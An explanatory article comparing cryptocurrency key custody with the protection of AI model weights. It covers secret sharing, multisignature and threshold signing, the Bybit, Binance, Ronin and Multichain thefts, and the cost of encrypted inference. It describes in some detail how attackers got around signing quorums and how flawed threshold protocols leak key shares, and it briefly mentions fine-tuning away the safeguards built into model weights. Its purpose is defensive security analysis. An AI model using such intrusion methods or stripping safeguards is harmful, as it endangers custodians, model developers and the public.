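# What cryptocurrency custody failures do and do not teach about guarding AI model weights

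## What is guarded in each case, and what does a quorum do?

Cryptocurrency custodians keep other people's digital coins safe by guarding secret numbers called signing keys, because whoever has the right key can move the coins. Custodians have long divided control of these keys among several people or machines, so that one bribed employee or infected laptop is not enough to empty an account. The smallest group that can act is a quorum, written k-of-n. In a 3-of-5 arrangement, any three of the five holders can act. AI companies now need to guard the weights of their trained models, which are expensive to produce but cheap to copy, and some proposals for protecting them also use quorums.

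### Signing keys and model weights

A cryptocurrency is essentially a public ledger, a record of who owns which coins. Thousands of computers each keep a copy, and anyone can read it. Coins belong to addresses, which work roughly like account numbers. To move coins, the owner writes a transfer order and attaches a digital signature, a number computed from the order and a secret signing key, which is typically 32 bytes long. Every computer in the network can check the signature using a matching public key, but nobody can feasibly derive the secret key from the public one. If the signature is valid, the transfer goes through, even if the signer is a thief who has the owner's key.

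A wallet is the software or device that holds keys and produces signatures. On ledgers that can run programs, such as Ethereum, a wallet may itself be a program on the ledger that releases coins under rules its owner has set. In either case, the coins are entries on the ledger, not contents of the device, and the key gives its holder the power to change those entries. Custodians keep some keys "hot", meaning connected and ready for use, and others "cold", meaning offline until people deliberately bring them out.

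Model weights are the learned numbers in a trained AI model. Training adjusts them over weeks or months of computing, and a checkpoint is a copy that the company saves during training or at the end. Inference is the use of the trained model, in which a computer runs a user's text through a long calculation with the weights to produce a reply. The research organisation RAND (2024) singled out weights for protection because they are the end product of everything expensive in AI development. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, at hundreds of millions of dollars.

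A thief avoids all of that spending. Running a stolen model takes computing power, which RAND priced at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, meaning how its calculations are laid out, but might be able to infer this from the weights. The developer's safeguards would not hold the thief back for long either. Many safeguards are in the weights, and researchers have removed them with relatively little extra training while keeping the model's full capabilities, according to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda based on interviews and a workshop with experts from industry, government and civil society.

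| | Signing key | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Typically 32 bytes | Up to terabytes (RAND's 2024 figure) |
| What a theft does | A copied key lets the thief remove the coins | Copies the weights; the original stays where it was |
| How often it is in use | Whenever someone signs: often for hot keys, rarely for cold ones | Continuously, while the model serves users |
| Who wants it | Thieves after money, some of them working for states | Anyone from amateur hackers to nation-states |
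| What the owner loses | The coins | Sole possession, and control over how people use the model |

One terabyte of weights is about thirty billion times as large as a signing key, which a person could copy onto a scrap of paper. The last two rows of the table matter just as much for what follows. A custodian's loss is financial and falls on the custodian and its customers, but a stolen model can harm people who have never dealt with the company that trained it. RAND therefore treats the subject as a matter of national security as well as commerce.

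How strong the guard should be depends on the attacker, and RAND defines its five security levels accordingly. A system at Security Level 1 (SL1) can likely thwart amateurs, including experienced hackers who attack at random. SL2 is meant to stop most professional but opportunistic attempts. SL3 is meant to stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders such as disgruntled employees, and it is the first level at which RAND lists multiparty authorization, which requires more than one person to approve a sensitive action. SL4 is meant to stop most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, which can mount more than a hundred of them a year. SL5 is meant to stop the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. An industry group, the SL5 Task Force, wants AI companies to be able to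 reach it by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people, years of time and up to $1 billion. Distrust's *Crypto-Asset Custody Threat Modeling* takes a similar approach for cryptocurrency custodians, with four levels that start from a low-skilled individual who targets users of many custodians at once.

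### Splitting a secret

The basic tool for dividing control is secret sharing, which Adi Shamir and George Blakley invented independently in 1979. Shamir's version relies on the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line. If the secret is the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder has a different point on the line, any two holders can find the secret together, but one cannot find it alone.

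A toy version with three holders, any two of whom suffice, fits in a few lines. The arithmetic is modulo 11, which means that numbers wrap round after 10 as hours do on a clock, so that 11 becomes 0 and 13 becomes 2. Suppose the secret is 7. The person setting up the scheme picks a slope at random, say 3, which gives the line 7 + 3z, and works out the shares:

- Holder 1 gets the value at z = 1, which is 10.
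- Holder 2 gets the value at z = 2, which is 13, or 2 modulo 11.
- Holder 3 gets the value at z = 3, which is 16, or 5 modulo 11.

Now holders 1 and 2 want the secret back. Each multiplies their share by a number called a Lagrange coefficient, which depends only on which holders have turned up:

- Holder 1's coefficient is (0 − 2)/(1 − 2) = 2.
- Holder 2's coefficient is (0 − 1)/(2 − 1) = −1, which is 10 modulo 11.

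The sum is 2 × 10 + 10 × 2 = 40, and subtracting 33 leaves 7. Holders 1 and 3 would use the coefficients 7 and 5, and holders 2 and 3 would use 3 and 9. Both pairs also get 7.

A single share reveals nothing about the secret. Holder 1 knows that the line has height 10 at z = 1, but each of the eleven possible secrets is consistent with that point for exactly one slope. (If the secret were 4, the slope would be 6.) Because the slope was chosen at random, all eleven secrets remain equally likely, and no amount of computing power helps. Larger quorums use a curve instead of a line. A k-of-n scheme uses a polynomial of degree k − 1, so a 3-of-5 scheme uses a parabola. Real systems replace 11 with a prime number nearly eighty digits long.

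Secret sharing protects a secret only while it is in storage. When the holders combine their shares, the machine that reconstructs the secret has all of it and can keep a copy. The blockchain security firm BlockSec calls this reconstruction the single point of failure when custodians use secret sharing for signing keys.

### Three ways to use a quorum

A multisignature wallet avoids the problem because no key is split. Each holder has their own complete signing key, and the ledger's rules require a minimum number of valid signatures before any coins move. The quorum authorises only the exact transaction its members signed. On a ledger that runs programs, though, a transaction can also change the wallet's own rules, and a quorum that signs such a change may give away much more than it would in a single transfer.

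For this reason *Safer cold storage on Ethereum* (2025), by the software security firm Trail of Bits, recommends two separate multisignature wallets. One needs perhaps two of three signatures and can send coins only to pre-approved addresses. The other needs more, for example four of seven, and can change the list of approved addresses, the spending limits and the built-in delays, but cannot move funds. An attacker who captures one quorum still lacks the powers of the other.

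Threshold signing instead uses a single signing key that exists only as shares. The industry sells this as MPC (multi-party computation) custody, and IPTF, the Ethereum Foundation's task force on privacy for institutions, describes how a custodian runs it. The signing machines first generate their shares jointly, so the full key never exists anywhere. When a request comes in, a policy engine (a program that holds the custodian's rules) checks the amount, the destination and the required approvals. If the request passes, each machine in a quorum computes a partial signature from its own share, and the system combines these into one ordinary signature. In IPTF's example, a bank divides control of a tokenised bond between its compliance, operations and treasury departments, and two of the three must take part in any transfer.

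This quorum authorises one signature on one message, so a second transfer needs a second round. Outsiders see less of the process than they do with a multisignature wallet because, as BlockSec notes, the finished signature looks on the ledger like any single person's. The ledger therefore cannot enforce the custodian's rules about who approves what, and the custodian's own machines have to. As a result, a compromised or badly configured policy engine can release signatures that break the rules even when every share is secure, a threat that IPTF lists.

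Neither arrangement fits model weights, since nobody signs anything with them. The natural counterpart is quorum-released decryption, in which the company keeps the weights encrypted and a quorum controls the key. The chain runs as follows:

1. The company encrypts the weights with a data key, a random number that is typically 32 bytes long.
2. It encrypts, or "wraps", the data key with a second key and stores the wrapped data key next to the encrypted weights.
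3. It splits the second key into shares, gives one to each holder and destroys the original.
4. When a machine has to run the model, a quorum of holders releases shares to it. The machine rebuilds the second key, unwraps the data key and decrypts the weights into its memory.

The quorum therefore guards a key about as small as a signing key and never handles the terabytes of weights. The mathematics of the previous section applies to this key unchanged.

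The parts of this chain appear in separate published designs. *Tessera* (2026), a scheme for protecting models that run on users' own devices, has the first two steps. The developer encrypts each model under its own random 256-bit key, then encrypts that key so that only one particular chip can recover it. When the model loads, the chip checks the identity of the requesting application and, if it matches, passes the key to its decryption hardware without any human involvement. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026), which describes a platform for checking the outputs of AI models, has the last two steps. Several key servers hold shares of a private key and release them only to an enclave, a sealed-off part of a processor, that has passed attestation by producing a signed statement from the hardware about the code it has loaded. The enclave then rebuilds the key. That key protects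 users' prompts and the model's replies, not the weights, so combining the two designs into a quorum over weights is an inference, though a fairly short one.

A company could also require several people's approval without using cryptographic shares. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues calls for two people to authorise operations on the most sensitive weights, through either a cryptographic split or an approval workflow in which software counts the approvals. The aim is to limit how many people can access the weights on their own. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the same aim for Google DeepMind. Some of the experts RAND interviewed insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with authorised access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a deep cut unnecessary or unworkable.

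Whatever the mechanism, a quorum of this kind authorises a machine to have the weights, which is broader than authorising a signature. The machine can then answer any number of questions without further approval from the holders, and an attacker who controls it can copy the weights out. A thief who tricks a decryption quorum once may therefore get the whole asset, whereas tricking a signing quorum once yields a single transaction, though that transaction may be very large.

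The permission can be narrower when the machine enforces limits. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* describes a trial of this approach that OpenMined ran with Anthropic and the UK government's AI Safety Institute.

According to that 2025 paper, Anthropic supplied a model and the institute supplied test questions about biology, and neither was supposed to see the other's material. The model and the questions went into a secure enclave, where each party could approve or deny the computations. The evaluation took under two hours. This was in effect a 2-of-2 quorum over particular uses of a model, which is closer to signing transactions than to handing over a key. The set-up would still have to scale up to handle the largest models.

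Little published work compares cryptocurrency custody with weight security directly, so most claims about what one field can learn from the other are inferred from separate evidence about each. The closest published comparison concerns hardware. Custodians often keep keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs internally so that the key never leaves it. Gekker and colleagues discuss a similar "secure weight module" that would hold a model's weights and run inference inside one sealed device. They expect it to be much harder to build, because existing modules contain fairly simple cryptographic chips, whereas this one would need essentially a full AI processor. Decades of research have also gone into making the operations of the older devices provably safe, and there is no equivalent yet for inference. Gekker and colleagues estimate that the complete device is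 several years from production. They leave open who should generate, hold and replace its keys. In today's confidential computing (running programs in hardware that shields their memory from the machine's operator), the hardware vendor does this by default.

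## How did quorums fail in cryptocurrency thefts?

A quorum protects coins only if four conditions hold, and the mathematics of splitting a secret does not guarantee them. The holders must know what they are approving, and the signing machines must accept instructions only from authorized people. One intruder must not be able to reach several holders at once, and the signing software must not leak the shares while using them. Each condition has failed at least once, though the best evidence for leaky signing software comes from researchers' demonstrations, not thefts.

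### Signers who could not see what they were signing

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, lost about $1.5 billion on 21 February 2025 during what its staff took for a routine transfer. They were moving ether, the currency of the Ethereum ledger, out of a cold wallet that needed signatures from three of six key holders. The wallet was a multisignature program made by Safe, which supplies many large holders of ether, and the signers reviewed transactions on Safe's web page. Three signers, the last of them Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, saw the address and amount they expected on the page and approved the transfer on their hardware devices.

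The signers had signed a different order, which replaced the wallet's program with one the attacker had written. The attacker then used the new program to take about 400,000 ether within minutes.

The security firm Elastic traces the intrusion to a Safe developer's Mac. Someone had probably approached the developer on a service such as LinkedIn or Telegram and talked them into downloading a harmless-looking program. From there the attacker reached the cloud storage behind Safe's web page and changed the page's code two days before the theft. The change took effect only for Bybit's wallet, so other customers noticed nothing. The page showed Bybit's staff the transfer they intended but sent a different one to their signing devices.

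No key leaked, and the ledger applied its rules correctly, because three real holders had given valid signatures. But all three relied on the same web page to see what they were signing, so the attacker had to falsify only that page. A 6-of-6 wallet would have failed in the same way, because all six holders would have relied on the same page.

The hardware devices protected each signer's key from theft and gave the signer a second view of the order, but they displayed it as coded data that was hard to read. A signer who decoded the data on a separate computer would have seen that it did not match the page. Decoding is slow, skilled work for a transfer that looks like every other, and none of the three signers caught the difference. How much blame they deserve is arguable.

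Bybit also lost much more because the attacker's order changed the wallet's program, which exposed everything in the wallet. A false payment would have taken only the amount of that payment. This danger is why Trail of Bits advises keeping a separate quorum for rule changes.

### A signing service under an intruder's control

No person approved the transactions in the Binance theft. *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026) reports that Binance, the world's largest exchange, lost about $6.3 billion on 29 October 2026, the largest theft of anything on record. The coins came from hot wallets, where an exchange keeps some of its funds so that software can pay withdrawals quickly, at any hour, without asking a human. One of these wallets, Binance 14, had already sent 18.9 million transactions.

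The attackers started with the people who looked after Binance's wallets. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes at length the account Binance published on 3 November. In June, an engineer on the wallet team, whom Binance calls Engineer A, clicked on a malicious search advertisement and downloaded a doctored copy of Homebrew, a common tool for installing software on Macs. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and changed his credentials, but by then the attackers knew what his job was and who his colleagues were.

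In September someone posing as a project director contacted Engineer B through a real recruitment site. B interviewed with fake managers and then downloaded a coding test onto his work computer. The test contained malware that Binance's security software did not detect.

On 20 October the attackers used B's computer and an internal AI tool to take over the machines of Engineer A and a third engineer, C, who also worked on the wallets. Onchain Diary's *Binance Hack* points out that Binance does not explain how the AI tool made this possible. On A's machine the attackers found a token, a stored credential that allowed them to deploy containers (packaged programs) on Binance's systems. On the evening of 29 October they logged on to C's computer, used A's token to deploy a container, and launched a script against the wallet-signing service, which produces signatures for the hot wallets.

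The service began signing payments to the attackers at 20:05 UTC. Five wallets sent 233 million XRP, another cryptocurrency, in four minutes, and 18,270 bitcoin followed. These were ordinary transfers with valid signatures. For Binance 14, an Ethereum wallet that held more than $2.5 billion in 64 assets, the attackers had the service sign a delegation, which is more powerful than a transfer. Ethereum wallets have been able to sign delegations since May 2025. A delegation makes the wallet follow the instructions of a chosen program, and the attackers chose one of their own.

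The wallet's serial number kept changing as Binance paid customers, so the attackers did not know in advance what it would be when the delegation arrived. They got fifty delegations signed, with consecutive numbers. One matched and the rest failed. About three and a half minutes later, a single transaction took some $2.53 billion out of Binance 14 and left exactly one ether behind.

From then on the attackers did not need the signing service to empty that wallet. Binance suspended deposits and withdrawals as a precaution, but such a halt stops only payments from the exchange's own systems, so the attackers' program could keep moving coins. It took 823 million USDC, a currency pegged to the dollar, from a second account that Binance 14 controlled. Meanwhile, Binance's own operations kept adding funds to the wallet. The last unauthorised transfer, of nearly 3,000 ether, went through at 23:56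 UTC, almost four hours after the first. Binance cancelled the delegation at 00:10.

Binance found no evidence that any private key had leaked, according to its *Security Incident Update* of 30 October. Heffernan (2026), in *Binance*, reports that the blockchain analysis firm TRM Labs found that wallets on multiple ledgers had produced valid signatures for the attacker. At least one of the looted wallets, Binance 14, used multi-party computation, according to Onchain Diary's summary of the exchange's report, so its key existed only as shares. It is less clear whether the other looted wallets worked the same way.

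For Binance 14, splitting the key worked as intended and nobody stole it, but the machines that held the shares would compute their parts of a signature for any order the signing service sent them. Adding shares increases the number of machines a thief must break into to steal a key. A thief can still get a signature by controlling the point that sends orders to all those machines, and there may be only one such point.

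Splitting the key also hindered the rescue. Only a new signature from the same key could cancel the delegation, and nobody held the whole key. The attackers had been able to assemble the quorum with a script, but Binance's staff had to improvise a procedure while the attackers still controlled the wallet.

We have to infer which checks were missing, mostly from what the service let through. One engineer's token, used from another engineer's computer, was enough to deploy a new program that could reach the signing service. Either nobody else had to approve such a deployment or the attackers bypassed the approval. The service then signed enormous payments that no customer had requested, and fifty delegations in a row for a wallet normally used to pay out withdrawals. Muncaster writes that Binance has since strengthened the risk controls on its wallet service, so it presumably had some before.

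Bitget, another exchange, probably had the same weakness as Binance, since Donnelly says it lost $387 million "the same way" in September. The FBI attributes the Binance theft to TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group that it also blamed for the Bybit theft. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that North Korea has denied the Binance attack.

### Holders who were not independent

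A threshold such as five of nine offers less protection if breaking into one key holder makes it much easier to break into the next. This happened in the March 2022 theft from Ronin, a ledger that the game studio Sky Mavis built for its online game *Axie Infinity*. Players moved coins in and out through a bridge, which held their coins on Ethereum and released them when five of nine validators (computers that vouch for transactions) had signed.

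Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators. In November 2021 heavy traffic was slowing the system, so the Axie DAO, a community organisation that ran another validator, gave Sky Mavis permission to sign on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission. The following spring an attacker broke into Sky Mavis after deceiving an employee, got the company's four keys, and used the old permission to obtain a fifth signature. On 23 March 2022 the attacker took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, together worth about $620 million, in two withdrawals. Sky Mavis found out six days later.

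The protection from the bridge's five-of-nine quorum depended heavily on the validators being separate. Suppose that an attacker has a 5% chance of breaking into each validator, independently of the others. The chance of capturing at least five of the nine is then about 1 in 30,000. Now suppose that a single break-in at Sky Mavis yields four validators and a way to use a fifth, which is enough to meet the quorum. The chance is then at least 5%, or 1 in 20. The 5% is an invented figure, and the size of the gap depends on it. The second chance is about 1,500 times the first here, but only about 110 times if each break-in has a 10% chance of success.

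Control was even more concentrated at Multichain, a bridge between many ledgers, although it used threshold signing and kept its key shares on separate server nodes. On 6 July 2023, coins worth about $125 million began to leave its wallets without explanation. A week later, the remaining team announced that Chinese police had taken away the chief executive, known as Zhaojun, in May, along with his computers, phones and hardware wallets. The team said that all the servers holding key shares had been running under his personal cloud account.

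It has never become clear who moved the coins, though it might have been someone who had Zhaojun's devices, someone inside the project or an outside hacker. The answer makes little difference to why the quorum failed, because whoever controlled the cloud account could start, stop or copy every machine in it. The protocol was dividing the key between computers that one person controlled. Customers could not have detected this from the ledger, since a threshold signature does not show who holds the shares. At Ronin, an outsider could at least have asked who ran each validator.

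Unlike Multichain's, Bybit's six holders were separate people with separate keys, but they shared a source of information. The number of holders therefore has to be considered together with everything they have in common, such as an employer, a cloud account, software or a web page.

### Faults in threshold signing itself

In the cases so far, the cryptography worked as intended. It can also fail, and threshold signing gives it more chances to fail than storage does, because the holders of the shares must exchange messages to sign, and each message could reveal something about a share. The protocols therefore require each participant to send the others encrypted numbers with a proof that the numbers have the right form. If the software skips a proof or checks it badly, a dishonest participant can send malformed numbers and learn about the others' shares from their replies.

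In August 2023 two teams showed that widely used software had such gaps. Fireblocks, a custody technology company, published a set of flaws called BitForge that affected more than fifteen wallet providers. Some programs never checked that a participant's encryption settings were sound. Each time they signed with another holder, a participant who chose unsound settings could learn the remainder when that holder's share was divided by a small number. In the worst case, sixteen signatures were enough to recover the whole key.

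The toy example with the secret 7 shows why so few signings are needed. Holder 1 has the share 10 and knows that holder 2's share is a whole number from 0 to 10. Suppose a first signing reveals that holder 2's share is even, which leaves 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. If a second reveals that it leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, only 2 and 8 are possible. A third reveals that it also leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, which rules out 8. Holder 1 now knows both shares and can work out the secret alone, although holder 2 never gave the share away. Real keys are vastly larger, but the leaks in BitForge were larger too, and the remainders combine in the same way.

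The security firm Verichains reported the other set of flaws, called TSSHOCK. Programmers had made errors in implementing the proofs, such as repeating a check too few times or encoding numbers ambiguously, so false proofs could pass. A single malicious signer who knew how to exploit these errors could recover the full key, in some cases from one signing session, even if the wallet advertised a quorum of several holders. Both teams reported demonstrations, not thefts, and suppliers could repair the software.

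Thieves may have stolen a split key from a working system at Chainflip, a service for swapping coins between ledgers. It lost $12 million in November 2026 in an apparent key compromise, according to *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise*, an entry in Web3 Is Going Just Great's chronicle of cryptocurrency losses. Its quorum was nominally far stronger than any of the others. Signing required 100 of 150 validators, and the validators rotated every three days, so an intruder who collected shares slowly would find the early ones out of date.

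The term "key compromise" does not specify how the key was compromised. It is very unlikely that someone broke into 100 independent validators separately. Even if each of the 150 had a 50% chance of being under the attacker's control, the chance that at least 100 were would be only about 1 in 37,000. If the key did get out, the more plausible explanations are those in which the attacker did not have to break into 100 validators separately. All the validators might have run software with the same flaw, a few operators might have run most of them, or something might have gone wrong when one group of validators handed over to the next. The first would resemble BitForge and TSSHOCK, and the second would resemble Ronin. The theft is only weak evidence for any of these explanations.

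### The mathematics and the systems around it

In these thefts, no one is known to have recovered a secret from too few shares of a correctly built scheme. Shamir's guarantee that fewer than k shares reveal nothing still holds, but it covers only stored shares. Threshold signing needs additional guarantees for the messages holders exchange, which depend on proofs, on assumptions that certain calculations are too hard to carry out, and on code without mistakes. These additional guarantees failed in BitForge and TSSHOCK.

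The biggest losses began outside the quorum, in the systems that determined what it signed. A larger threshold would often not have prevented them. Bybit's other three holders would have seen the same web page, and more shares at Binance would have meant more machines following instructions from the same service. More servers would not have helped Multichain if they were also under Zhaojun's account. A higher threshold would have helped at Ronin, where the attacker had exactly the five signatures needed, and Sky Mavis later raised it to eight. Even there, the extra signatures added protection only because they came from validators that an intruder at Sky Mavis could not use.

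These cases, however, are famous mainly for their size. Attackers carried out 207 hacks in the first half of 2026 and took $972 million, according to TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High*. That averages less than $5 million per hack, and a few large break-ins account for most of the money. Later in the year, after a $319 million theft from the bitcoin-based Liquid Network, TRM Labs (2026) counted 333 incidents and about $1.73 billion in losses. The three largest thefts made up just over half of that amount. Binance then lost more than three times the $1.73 billion total in one evening. Many of the smaller incidents exploit bugs in programs on a ledger and may have nothing to do with quorums. The explanations also come largely from the victims, who have reason to describe their attackers as sophisticated.

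Thefts that a quorum prevented, such as when someone steals one of three key shares and cannot use it, rarely become public. Binance says it stopped 57 suspected North Korean attempts in 2026, which gives some idea of how many attacks fail, but not of how many failed because a key was split. The cases therefore cannot give a failure rate for quorums, and they do not show that a custodian would be just as safe with a single key. Thieves look for the easiest way in, so if splitting keys does make them hard to steal, successful thefts should mostly bypass the split, as most of the large ones here did.

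## Why can a signing key stay split while model weights must be decrypted to run?

The key to Binance 14 stayed in pieces throughout the theft because the machines holding its shares could compute signatures without combining them. AI companies, by contrast, decrypt a large language model's weights before running it. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic on running models in protected hardware, treats full decryption as a requirement because methods that compute on encrypted numbers are still too slow for models of this size. The requirement therefore depends on how much computation those methods take, which can be estimated.

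### Signing without putting the key together

The arithmetic is easiest to follow for Schnorr signatures, which Bitcoin has accepted since 2021. The owner of a key x picks a fresh random number k, called a nonce, and computes

s = k + e·x

Here e is the challenge, a number anyone can compute from the message, the public key and a public version of the nonce. The nonce hides the signing key x, because without the nonce anyone could divide s by e to get x.

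Take the key 7 from the earlier example, split so that holder 1 has the share 10 and holder 2 has the share 2. Their Lagrange coefficients are 2 and 10, so the key equals 2 × 10 + 10 × 2, modulo 11. If the nonce is also the sum of two parts, k₁ and k₂, the formula becomes

s = (k₁ + e × 2 × 10) + (k₂ + e × 10 × 2)

Holder 1 knows everything in the first bracket, and holder 2 knows everything in the second. Suppose they pick the nonce shares 4 and 5, and the challenge is 3:

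- Holder 1 computes 4 + 3 × 2 × 10 = 64, which is 9 modulo 11.
- Holder 2 computes 5 + 3 × 10 × 2 = 65, which is 10 modulo 11.

The two partial signatures add up to 19, which is 8 modulo 11. Someone with the whole key and the whole nonce, 9, would compute 9 + 3 × 7 = 30, which is also 8 modulo 11.

Outsiders can check this signature using powers of 2 modulo 23, which repeat after eleven steps. The public key is 2⁷, or 13. The holders publish 2⁴ = 16 and 2⁵ = 9 as public versions of their nonce shares, and multiplying these gives 6, the public version of the whole nonce. The signature is valid if 2⁸ equals 6 × 13³, and both equal 3. Anyone could work back from 13 to the key 7 in this small example, but nobody can do so with numbers of realistic size.

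This works because the formula is linear in the key, meaning it multiplies the key by a public number and adds another number. Each holder can do the same with their own share, and the results add up to a valid signature. Real protocols take extra precautions, for example to stop a dishonest holder from choosing a nonce share after seeing everyone else's.

Ethereum and older Bitcoin wallets use a different signature, ECDSA, which is harder to split. Its formula is s = k⁻¹(e + r·x), where r is a public number derived from the nonce. It multiplies the secret x by the secret k⁻¹, and the holders have only shares of each. If k⁻¹ is a₁ + a₂ and x is b₁ + b₂, the product is

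a₁b₁ + a₁b₂ + a₂b₁ + a₂b₂

Each holder can compute one of the outer terms alone, but the middle two each combine one holder's number with the other's. To compute those, the holders typically exchange encrypted numbers with proofs attached. BitForge found gaps in exchanges of this kind. Custodians accept the extra steps because each signature needs only a few such products.

### Why a language model is harder

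A language model breaks text into tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Most of the recent experiments use versions of Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters and 32 layers. *MOAI* (2026), a paper on encrypted inference, gives the dimensions of the model's largest matrices. One part of each layer multiplies a list of 4,096 numbers by two matrices with 14,336 columns each, then multiplies the result by a third matrix that reduces it to 4,096 numbers. Those three matrices contain about 176 million weights, or 5.6 billion across all layers, and every token requires a multiplication for each weight.

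Suppose two servers hold shares of every weight, so that each weight is the sum of two random-looking numbers, and both servers can read the user's prompt. For the first multiplication, each server simply multiplies the prompt by its own shares, as the holders of a split Schnorr key do. But the result is also split between the servers, so the next layer has to multiply split numbers by split weights. This produces the same kind of awkward cross terms as ECDSA, in enormous numbers.

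The servers could avoid this by revealing the intermediate results to each other and continuing with the unsplit numbers, but that would expose the weights. If both servers learn that multiplying 3 by a hidden weight gives 21, they know the weight is 7. Recovering a matrix that takes in 4,096 numbers is only a little harder, because 4,096 different inputs and their outputs supply enough equations to solve for every entry. A prompt of about 3,000 words contains that many tokens, and each token supplies one input. The intermediate results therefore have to stay split from the first layer to the last.

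Multi-party computation (MPC) can multiply two split numbers using random numbers prepared in advance. Suppose the servers hold shares of a weight, 7, and an input, 3. They also hold shares of two random numbers, 2 and 6, and of their product, which is 12, or 1 modulo 11. Neither server knows any of these five numbers. They proceed as follows:

1. The servers reveal the weight minus the first random number, 7 − 2 = 5, and the input minus the second, 3 − 6 = −3, or 8 modulo 11. The random numbers hide the weight and the input.
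2. Each server multiplies its share of the 6 by 5 and its share of the 2 by 8, then adds its share of the product. One server also adds 5 × 8 = 40.
3. The servers' results now add up to 30 + 16 + 1 + 40 = 87, which is 10 modulo 11. That is the right answer, since 7 × 3 = 21 is also 10.

Each new input needs new random numbers, because reusing a mask reveals how two hidden inputs differ. Real systems mask whole matrices at a time, which greatly reduces traffic, but the servers must still exchange messages in every layer for every new token.

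Between the matrix multiplications, the model also applies functions that are not simple sums and products. Some depend on whether a number is above or below a threshold, and a server cannot tell that from its own share. A share of 8 could belong to 3 if the other share is 6, or to 9 if the other share is 1. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) handles these steps by revealing the sum of the number and a random mask. Keys prepared in advance then let each server work out its share of the comparison from the masked number. For BERT-base, a small language model, such steps took 56% of the running time in the older system used for comparison and 42% in FuseFSS.

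### What computing on hidden numbers costs

Ma and colleagues processed 64 tokens with Llama-3.1-8B in 10.6 seconds on two workstation GPUs, one for each side. The run also used 160 GB of single-use keys, which took another 6.6 seconds to generate. Cutting the input to 16 tokens only reduced the processing time to 6.2 seconds. Extrapolating from these timings gives roughly 5 seconds for a single token. At that rate, a 100-word reply would take over ten minutes.

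Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) needs only one server. It encrypts numbers so that adding or multiplying them in encrypted form gives the encrypted sum or product. Each multiplication reduces how much further calculation an encrypted number can undergo, so the server must periodically refresh it in a slow step called bootstrapping. FHE also cannot directly compute the model's functions that require more than addition and multiplication, so programmers replace them with polynomials that are accurate only within a range chosen beforehand.

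*An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported processing a 128-token prompt in 366 seconds on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU. Two months later, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight.

The speed of ordinary inference on a short prompt depends mainly on how fast the GPU can read the weights from its memory. Llama-3-8B's weights take up about 16 GB at two bytes each. An H100 can read 3.35 terabytes a second (You et al.), so one pass through the model takes at least 5 milliseconds. The workstation GPUs in the MPC experiment would need about 10 milliseconds. The ratios below are estimates that use these ideal times. Real programs are slower, so the true ratios may be roughly half as large.

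| Method | Input | Hardware | Time | Estimated ratio to ordinary inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPC between two servers | 64 tokens | Two RTX PRO 6000 GPUs | 10.6 s | 1,000 |
| FHE, September 2026 | 128 tokens | One H100 | 366 s | 75,000 |
| FHE, November 2026 | 128 tokens | One H100 | 94.5 s | 20,000 |
| FHE, November 2026 | 128 tokens | Eight H100s | 25.3 s | 5,000, with eight times the hardware |

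The FHE times cover only reading the prompt. Writing the reply can be even slower per token, because the server handles tokens one at a time and cannot spread the work over a whole prompt. The operations *MOAI* lists for one token take at least 24 seconds of GPU time per layer, or about 13 minutes for all 32 layers. That is more than 100,000 times the ideal time on an H100. *Cerium* (2025), an earlier system for encrypted inference, tested its encrypted Llama on multiple-choice questions because it could not process enough tokens for the standard benchmarks.

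RAND puts the price of ordinary inference at under half a cent per thousand tokens. If the same ratios held for the models RAND had in mind, a thousand tokens would cost up to $5 with MPC and up to about $100 with the fastest single-GPU FHE result. A company might pay $5 for a few very sensitive questions, but it could not serve the public at that price. The experiments also used a small model, while the largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic.

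Even these figures are probably too low for protecting weights, because the experiments were designed to hide the user's prompt from the server. Fan and colleagues give the server unencrypted weights and state that they do not protect them, and Ma and colleagues treat the weights as public by default. Encrypting the weights as well would take a lot of memory. *Cachemir* (2026), which generates encrypted text with models up to Llama-3-8B, packs 32,768 numbers into an encrypted block of up to 29 MB. At that rate, eight billion encrypted weights could fill 7 terabytes.

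*PrivDNN* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2026) encrypts part of the model and sends the model to the user, who can run it without being able to read the encrypted part. Encrypting everything was too slow even for the small image-recognition networks in the paper, so the scheme encrypts only the neurons that contribute most to accuracy, which reduces time and memory by up to 97%. A thief still gets the rest of the network unencrypted, and the scheme assumes that the thief does not have the owner's training data. That assumption would be risky for a language model, because much of its training text is public and a thief could probably retrain the missing part.

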